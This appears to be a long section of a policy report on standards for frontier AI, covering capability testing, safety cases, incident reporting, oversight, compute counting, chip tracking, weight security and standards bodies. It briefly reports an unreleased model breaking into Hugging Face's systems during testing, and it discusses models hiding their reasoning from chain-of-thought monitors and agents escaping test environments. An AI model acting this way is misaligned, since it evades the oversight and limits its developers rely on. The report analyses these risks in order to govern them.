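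A reporting standard could require a minimum number of attempts and a record of each one. To make results comparable, it could also have every laboratory carry out one run with a common set of tools and limits, in addition to a best effort that shows how much its model can do. Limits on generated text are more useful than limits on time, since the same model does more work in half an hour on faster chips. Each laboratory would also need to identify the exact model version and state whether the model's safeguards were switched on.

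Which test result should count depends on the danger being assessed. A criminal can try ten times and install a debugger, so the second laboratory's test is closer to deliberate misuse. The EU code similarly calls for testers to match the resources a realistic attacker would have.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an attempt to show that a company can go ahead, which test results alone do not establish. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a frontier model, the main claim might be that it cannot help a novice attack a power grid. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the model fails the relevant tasks and that the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed, and support each with evidence. *Safety cases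 for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage companies to write safety cases and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of safety cases from deployment to training. It proposes that companies should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

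卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague who did not help draft the safety case then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If somebody finds a problem that may invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published the guidelines.

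The dissenting report addresses a known weakness of safety cases, which is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the same company. OpenAI has also begun to bring in outside organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which a standard could adapt for other developers.

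A standard could soon specify what a safety case must contain, including any dissent and the conditions under which its argument lapses, but it could not yet specify how much evidence is enough. Reviewers in older industries know from experience how equipment tends to fail. A new model may behave in ways that its predecessors did not, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same safety case.

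### Incident reporting

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026) calls for international standards focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) lists three subjects the standards would cover: how companies classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels; human oversight, including which automated research should trigger immediate human review; and how to measure progress towards self-improvement and the amount of autonomous research inside a company. OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Governments would decide whether to write them into law.

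An incident standard would define what counts as an incident, how serious it is, whom to tell and how quickly. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the standards should cover incidents in test settings as well as in the real world. A rule that covered only released products would have missed the incident that OpenAI cited as a preview of the risks, in which an unreleased model got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test.

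Parts of a standard for reporting incidents already exist. Under the EU code, a company has two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health or rights, or to property or the environment. Lehane wants developers to notify an organisation if, during development or testing, a model bypasses the organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, changes or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

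Severity levels need more work. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and then reads a few public web pages has done almost no damage, so a scale based only on damage would rank the incident near the bottom, even though the escape itself is alarming. Two ratings would be more informative, one for the harm and one for how far the system went beyond its permissions.

Raw incident counts can also mislead. A developer that monitors all its agents will find more incidents than one that checks a small sample, so it may look less safe. Reports should therefore state how much activity the company monitored. None of this requires new research, though some of the disclosures would embarrass companies.

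### Human oversight

A rule that people must oversee AI systems means little unless it states what they see, how soon they must respond and what they can stop. Under one requirement in OpenAI's training guidelines, which an auditor could check, someone must acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time or the training run pauses automatically. Lehane says that for Astra, the company also monitors complete records of what the model does, including its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer).

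Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would agree on which automated research needs immediate review. Obvious candidates are cases where an agent edits the code that monitors it, asks for wider access, or changes how its successor will be trained. Listing such events is easier than detecting them without overwhelming the reviewers. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers have 1,000 false alarms to deal with every day.

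Testers can measure a monitor by planting known kinds of misbehaviour and counting how many it catches. This test does not measure how well the monitor would catch misbehaviour that nobody planted, especially if the model is trying to avoid notice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less dependable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives three reasons from an essay by Pachocki. Reasoning now mixes with communication that the company has to supervise, which gives models an incentive to tidy up their reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

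A standard that required companies to monitor chains of thought could become outdated even if every company still complied with it. A safer standard would require companies to provide regular evidence that whatever method they use still works.

### Measuring how much AI research is automated

Governments have a clear reason to want this information, because if AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, capabilities could advance faster than safety work or regulation. In June 2026, OpenAI asked CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to treat self-improvement as an urgent priority and develop standards for independent assessments that keep policymakers informed about it, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

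So far, companies mostly define their own milestones and judge whether they have reached them. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own metrics, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks (Fortune, 2026). Another company could use the same term for a much weaker or stronger system. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions.

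The share of work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up progress. If AI did half of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go only twice as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. More generally, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work, the project can go at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The total must include all the work, even waiting for experiments to finish. A company whose models write nearly all of its code may gain little speed if writing code wasn't what slowed it down.

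A standard could require companies to report the share of a fixed list of research tasks that AI completes without help, how long each task would take a skilled person, how often people reject the results, and how quickly the company's models are improving. A company could influence these figures by choosing easy tasks, so an outsider would need to choose or at least inspect the list. Developers will resist publishing the figures in full because they reveal a lot about a company's competitive position. Confidential reports to a government would avoid that problem at home but would not make results comparable between countries.

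### Shared checks at capability thresholds

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in *People must remain in control of the future* (quoted by the education researcher Downes, 2026, under the same title). One is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how much smarter than people AI becomes. The other is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past a capability threshold. The first check would depend on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

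OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure of capability. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity measures how well it predicts a text on average. If the tokens that actually appear had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in four would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki expects AI-driven research might bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

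Perplexity takes little computation and works on any text. Comparing companies' scores would take care, because companies divide text into tokens differently and one of them may have trained on the test text. A standard could deal with both problems by scoring models per character on new, secret documents. A more serious objection is that reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model a far more capable agent without making it better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone might miss the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a report published on 1 December.

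That report usefully distinguishes a score that shows when a model needs closer examination from the examination itself. OpenAI has suggested a score but has not described what evidence would pass the monitoring check. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also notes that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits.

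That is a fair description of the current text, though a binding rule could use the same structure. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with September's, which ruled out approval requirements. If a developer must demonstrate its safeguards before proceeding, somebody has to decide whether the demonstration is good enough.

### Which subjects are ready

The subjects that are easiest to standardise tend to restrict developers least. In order of readiness:

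1. Incident reporting comes first. Companies can agree on definitions and deadlines before anyone knows how to prevent the incidents, and the EU code supplies a working model. The main gap is a common severity scale.
2. Risk management has the most mature texts, and developers already follow many of the steps. It comes second because the general standards need rewriting for frontier models, and an auditor can approve the process without learning much about the model.
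3. Capability testing is ready for reporting rules like those in the example. Fixed test sets are less suitable, since models and their tools change too quickly.
4. Human oversight is partly ready. An auditor can check response times and who has the power to stop a run, but no test yet shows that a monitor would catch a model that was hiding something.
5. Safety cases could have a common format soon. They rank lower because the format matters less than the verdict, and reviewers have no shared basis for reaching one.
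6. Measures of automated research lack an agreed unit, and companies hold nearly all the data.
7. Common thresholds for action come last. They need comparable tests, a way to turn capabilities into estimates of risk, and agreement between countries on how much risk to accept. Better science would help with the first two.

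## What could standards cover in chips and data centres?

Standards are most directly relevant to compute policy when they cover hardware. A law may cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, an export licence may depend on where a chip is, and a water utility may ask how much water a data centre will use. Each of these requires an agreed method of measurement. How well a data centre protects its model weights is harder to measure, because it depends on who is trying to steal them.

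### Counting training compute

California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Governments mostly rely on the developer's own figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware and found that the EU, the UK and the United States all lacked an independent technical means of checking such figures.

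For a typical model, a good estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing each token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 4 percent below California's threshold, so small decisions about what to count can change the model's legal status.

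| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Initial training, plus learning from 1.5 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning | 9.96 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same, plus writing those 1.5 trillion tokens | 1.008 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Initial training, plus the work of another 400-billion-parameter model that wrote 10 trillion of the 40 trillion tokens | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
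| The same, if the developer kept only a third of what that model wrote | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training on those answers takes six. The second and third rows differ only in whether the developer counts the operations used to generate the answers. California's definition includes reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generated, while a recital of the EU AI Act includes it. Neither provision mentions text that the developer generated and then threw away.

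Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of them, its initial training would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold too. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which can increase the number of operations by a third without changing the finished model.

A regulator could instead estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For example, 50,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of it, would take about 56 days to perform 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 42 percent, the total over the same period would be above 10²⁶. An outsider would struggle to measure that share closely enough to tell whether the total was above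 10²⁶.

A standard could settle most of these questions about counting compute by listing the stages to include, specifying which parameters to count and requiring a margin of error. Two assessors with the developer's logs would then get nearly the same total, so compute counting is one of the subjects most ready for a standard.

Even a precise count of training compute can be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into a smaller model below the threshold. Fine-tuning can add capabilities for less than 1 percent of the original compute. A developer can also make a model more capable without more training by letting it use more compute on each answer. A developer could also try to hide a training run by splitting it between cloud providers. BLOOM, an open model from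 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which its developers could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs. A counting standard could require developers to include the teacher's training and add up their use of every provider, but a regulator would still need the providers' records to check the total.

### Checking where a chip is

An exporter may not know where a chip is after delivery. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher on compute policy, who describes shell companies in countries such as Malaysia that import chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips.

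Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its export licence says it should be. GPS is a poor fit, because its signals rarely get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative uses timed signals:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
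3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore sends it a message and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server, or within 600 if part of the route is a radio link, where signals travel at the speed of light. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

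If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Hainan. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or that the network was busy. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps distinguish the two. Extra delay can only make a chip seem farther away, so it causes false alarms for honest owners but does not help a smuggler make a distant chip look close.

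A smuggler could also extract a chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia reply on behalf of a chip in China, or keep the chip offline so that it does not reply at all. Near a border, the distance limit may be too loose to be useful, because a chip 400 kilometres from Hanoi could be in either Vietnam or China.

Timed signals also cannot identify who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, gives the example of a server in Singapore that might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company training a model. A chip can pass every location test while a prohibited customer uses it remotely.

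Ansari considers software-based timing achievable in the near term, while versions that resist physical tampering still need research. One estimate in Ansari's review puts the cost of a few dozen landmark servers at under $1 million over several years. Transformer reports another estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers, or about $25,000 per server. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months, according to a *Financial Times* investigation.

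A standard could specify how quickly a chip must sign a landmark server's challenge, since every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. It could also cover who runs the servers, how often they test each chip, and how long a chip may go without responding before its owner has to explain. Importing countries would have a reason to take part, because they may object to servers that only the United States controls.

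### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the government 180 days to require location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. Under that text, the Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and finish them within a year. Each exported data centre chip would need a security mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had diverted it to a country such as China. The department could accept:

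- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company that controls them or another entity the department considers reliable;
- timed signals from landmark servers;
- another method that gives significant confidence.

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and make exporters report chips that fail a check. The text does not direct it to require kill switches, geofencing or changes to hardware, and the requirements would not apply to chips in the United States. The commerce secretary could waive them under several conditions, including an undue burden on US competitiveness. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the March version, estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

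The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, approved adding it to the defence bill on 3 December. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026), published on 9 December, reports that the House's final version of the defence bill included it and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

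### Arguments over chip tracking

Supporters argue that the technology already exists. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip and notes that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use. Support crosses party lines, as Dorsey (2026) also favours timed signals in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

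The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

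Nvidia's larger concern has been that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei. Transformer reports that after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company denied that they contained kill switches or back doors. Yet on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although software that works for cooperative customers may not stop a smuggler.

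Security critics worry that a tracking feature could open chips to other kinds of access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher found a major flaw in that access the following year. The comparison fits the original bill better than the June text, because the original required officials to study ways to disable smuggled chips, and the critics expected tracking to need extra components. Timed signals reuse an identity feature that the chips already have, but they still require new software. A flaw in that software could affect chips in American data centres if Nvidia uses it everywhere.

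*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), an online post whose writer claims no legal expertise, objects from the opposite side that the bill allows periodic audits without requiring them to be random. This criticism is fair. Suppose 1 percent of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing. An auditor who checks 300 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the owner knows the audit date and can bring the chips back for the day, the chance is close to zero.

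The Commerce Department would have to decide when an audit is as good as a timed signal. A standard could help by setting a common test for every method, such as the chance of detecting a given number of missing chips within a month. In July 2025 trade associations asked for a "technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress passed anything. A similar demand is that companies first validate the technology at a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund responds that nobody can do so without deploying it. The department could avoid this impasse by starting with a few large customers and basing the detailed requirements on the results.

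### Protecting data centres and model weights

Model weights are computer files, so a thief can steal them without moving any chips. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack them. It proposes five security levels, each describing the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
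|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

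The lowest levels rely mostly on good corporate security. Level 3 adds protection against employees who steal or take bribes, with fewer copies of the weights and tighter limits on who can read them. The top levels call for isolated systems and specialised hardware. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

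Existing security standards do not match these levels. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess its own risks and choose suitable controls, so a company that can stop only amateurs and one that can stop a criminal gang may hold the same certificate. ISO/IEC 22237, which covers data centre buildings, addresses threats such as intruders and fire but not someone copying weights over the network. NIST SP 800-172, from the US standards agency, comes closer because it addresses skilled and persistent attackers. However, it is designed to protect sensitive government information, which, unlike model weights, does not usually need to be read by thousands of chips at once.

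A better standard could include tests of what an attacker can do. A test for level 3 could closely follow RAND's figures, with a company giving ten specialists several months and $1 million to try to steal a dummy set of weights. No company could run an equivalent test for level 5, so assessors would have to rely on the system's design and on intelligence about real attacks.

Some requirements would be easier to check, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights, which an auditor can measure. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than a week, which would give the company time to notice. The limit suits a data centre used for training better than one that serves millions of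 customers, where a lot of data leaves legitimately.

Special hardware can also keep the weights encrypted while a chip is using them. Nvidia built this feature into the H100, but Ansari reports that it did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, such as frontier training. Such features also protect less well against someone who can open the machine, which matters when the weights are stored in a rented data centre abroad.

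### Reporting energy and water

Measurement is much further along for energy and water, where ISO and IEC already publish a family of data centre measures, ISO/IEC 30134. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20 percent. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Other parts cover carbon emissions, renewable energy and heat reuse.

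Operators need to report these figures together. For example, two sites might each have computing equipment that draws a steady 100 megawatts. One cools it by evaporating water and has a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 1.8. The other uses sealed cooling and has a PUE of 1.3 and a WUE of 0.1. The first draws 15 megawatts less power in total but uses about 1.6 billion litres of water a year, compared with 88 million at the second. A dry region might reasonably prefer the second site despite its worse PUE.

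PUE can also get worse when a site becomes more efficient. If a site's computers use 100 megawatts and its overheads 20, its PUE is 1.2. If new computers do the same work on 80 megawatts and the overheads stay the same, the PUE rises to 1.25, even though the site uses a sixth less power. Reports should therefore include total energy and water use as well as the ratios. A 2024 EU regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to send such figures to a European database.

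None of these measures shows how much energy a particular model needs. ISO/IEC 21031, from 2024, gives a method for calculating carbon emissions per unit of software use, but the company chooses the unit. An AI company that counts short answers will report lower emissions per answer than one that counts long ones. Measuring emissions on a common set of tasks would fix this, though someone would have to update the tasks often.

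Energy records can also serve as a rough check on reported compute. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example, with their servers and networking, might draw 70 megawatts and use about 93 gigawatt-hours in 56 days. A regulator could not tell from the meter whether the run had crossed 10²⁶ operations, but could see that a developer who reported a tenth of the true figure had used far more electricity than the reported run would need. The extra electricity might have gone to other work, such as climate simulations, which Ansari notes can look similar to AI training. No published study has measured how often a method based on power use would mistake other work for AI training.

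### Which hardware checks work now

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by readiness. The table gives a selection.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, reporting against compute thresholds |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, software-based location verification, chip registries |
| Needs research | Counters built into chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches |
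| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it |

The ratings are one author's assessment of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private. A "usable now" rating can also depend on customers cooperating. For example, software that monitors power and network use has identified AI training on cloud systems with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work.

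The research category includes the tools that rival governments would need most. A counter inside each chip could record how many operations it performed, so a regulator wouldn't have to trust the developer's total. The H100 already has performance counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software may be able to alter them. In proof of training, the developer would regularly save copies of the unfinished model and a record of the data used, and an inspector would rerun a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results match. Current versions are not provably secure, and the inspector needs computers that both sides trust.

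Ansari cites an estimate that such chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By then, China may be making more of its own advanced chips, and it would have no reason to add features that the US government wanted. Importing countries may also refuse chips that a foreign government can switch off. Ansari recommends that governments start with common rules for chip registries and for identity checks on cloud customers, neither of which requires new chips.

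## Can the existing standards bodies keep up with frontier AI?

If governments want common rules for reporting incidents, testing models or counting compute, the obvious body to write them is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001. It usually needs two or three years to produce a standard, while frontier developers release new models every few months. This delay matters more for tests than for definitions or reporting procedures, which go out of date more slowly.

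### How SC 42 makes a standard

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and was working on another 61, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had 49 participating members, each a national standards body with one vote, and 26 observers. More than 800 experts contribute to the drafts.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rulebook, a project normally goes through six stages:

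1. A national body, or an outside organisation with full liaison status, proposes the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must offer experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. Its experts speak for themselves, not for their countries.
3. National bodies comment on the draft, and the working group revises it.
4. National bodies vote on the text in a 12-week enquiry ballot.
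5. If the text then needs technical changes, they vote again on a final draft.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

To pass the enquiry ballot, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions do not count. If 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, the quarter limit is the stricter rule, and the draft needs 30 votes in favour. Eleven countries could therefore block it if they gave technical reasons, but neither the United States nor China could do so alone.

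ISO gives projects 18, 24 or 36 months, and some need the full 36. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has been amending ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI terms, to cover newer kinds of system. In April 2024 it extended the amendment's timetable to 36 months, with publication due in October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Although the standard only defines terms, the amendment is due nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT.

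The committee has begun to take on more urgent subjects, including the reporting of AI incidents and the risks of generative AI. However, in its 2025 roadmap, the working group on computational methods put a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. OpenAI aims to have a system that sets its own research questions by March 2028.

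### Who sits in the room

Americans hold several of the senior positions. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, whom the US put forward, is chair until the end of 2027. Irish experts lead two of the five permanent working groups, and an American, a Japanese and a Chinese expert lead one each.

Formal membership is a poor guide to influence. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that richer countries send larger delegations and speak more, while members from the Global South often abstain. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some of these companies also place staff on several national committees, which gives them influence over more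 than one vote.

OpenAI and some other frontier developers, which have little commercial need for shared standards, were largely absent from SC 42 when Roberts and Ziosi did their research. The committee can therefore have too much industry influence overall while still having too little knowledge of frontier models.

### How the other bodies compare

ITU, a United Nations agency, gives governments the main role. IEEE works mostly through individual engineers and companies. ETSI, a European body that began in telecommunications, works through organisations that pay to join. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee writing standards for the EU AI Act.

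| Body | Speed | AI expertise | Openness | Chinese participation | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 18 to 36 months after members approve a project | Broad, but thin on frontier models | Countries vote; national bodies choose the experts | Full member, leads one working group | The WTO recognises ISO and IEC |
| ITU | Can approve a finished text in months | Stronger in networks than in frontier models | Governments, plus companies and universities that join | Very active | The WTO recognises it |
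| IEEE | Often several years | Strong in engineering | Individuals and companies worldwide | Open to Chinese engineers and companies, though Americans are overrepresented | Governments may cite its standards |
| ETSI | Months for some specifications | Strong in security and networks | Organisations worldwide, for a fee | Chinese companies can join | Official European standards body |
| JTC 21 | Over three years from the EU's request to the first standard | Broad, with much borrowed from SC 42 | European national bodies choose the experts | No Chinese vote; European subsidiaries may supply experts | Its standards can help show compliance with the AI Act |
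| National committees | Varies; fewer parties have to agree | Can recruit local developers | Varies by country | China has its own | Mainly national, unless an international body adopts the text |

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief, considers ISO and IEC more promising for AI than ITU. It cites criticism that ITU's weak procedures have let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major US companies have left. The brief also says IEEE is not truly international because so many of its participants are American. A drawback of ISO and IEC is that they charge for most of their standards.

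How fast a standards body works depends heavily on whether someone brings it a good draft. In January 2025 the British government published a code of practice on AI cyber security. ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April, although the full European standard took until the following winter. JTC 21 had a much harder job. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards covering most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, with an original deadline of April 2025. The first appeared in July 2026.

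JTC 21 and SC 42 can share drafts under the Vienna Agreement, which saves some duplication. But European officials found some of SC 42's texts inadequate for the AI Act, so companies may face different European and international standards on the same subject. JTC 21 also focuses mainly on uses of AI such as recruitment and medical devices, not on frontier models in general.

### What the Oxford interviews found

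Roberts and Ziosi, both at the University of Oxford, interviewed 50 people to find out which AI subjects suit standards bodies. They spoke to people who write standards, people in government and business who use them, and people in rival organisations. They chose the interviewees for variety, so the study can show which problems exist but not how common they are.

The interviews centred on one example, fairness in large language models. Besides low adoption and uneven participation, the interviewees worried that the process is too slow and that technical committees are uncomfortable with moral disagreements. For example, countries define discrimination differently. One interviewee said that a system following the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, would be illegal to use in Britain.

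Roberts and Ziosi consider three ways forward. One is for newer organisations to replace the traditional bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when it set most internet standards ahead of ISO. They doubt that this would work for AI safety, because companies needed internet standards for their products to connect and have weaker reasons to restrain their own models. ISO and IEC already have links to governments and certifiers that can give companies stronger reasons.

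The traditional bodies could also use their fast procedures more often. One lets a country submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry ballot. Another, for "publicly available specifications", does much the same for documents by approved outside organisations. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these routes are still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and that because they involve less scrutiny, they make it easier for companies to get their own text adopted.

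Under one proposal, standards bodies such as SC 42 would write higher-level standards on settled issues, mainly how companies manage their work. AI safety institutes and industry groups would handle leading-edge technical methods and revise them as models change.

This is persuasive on speed, but fairness may be an unusually difficult example. Governments disagree about fair hiring far more than about whether a chatbot should help someone make a nerve agent, so the study could overstate how much moral disagreement would delay a standard on catastrophic risks. It may also give too little weight to secrecy. A committee of 49 countries can discuss bias tests openly, but members would be reluctant to circulate detailed tests for biological weapons, and US export rules limit some of what Americans can share.

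### Work now aimed at the frontier

Two projects test the Oxford conclusion. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* announced INCITS 594202x, a US project to write a framework for managing the distinctive risks of frontier AI. The project covers the whole risk management process and mentions advanced cyber and biological threats as examples. INCITS, the American standards organisation in charge, invited companies, government, academics and civil society to take part.

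Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, promised that the standard would keep pace with the technology. The Forum's involvement could bring in the expertise that SC 42 lacks. It also gives the companies with the most to lose from a demanding standard a prominent role in writing it. INCITS has not announced a publication date, and the project's name lists the year only as "202x".

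The project would produce a framework for managing risk, which is the kind of higher-level document Roberts and Ziosi think standards bodies write well, even if the risks are new. It would be an American standard at first. The same organisation's AI committee represents the United States in SC 42, so it could later propose the text there or use the fast track.

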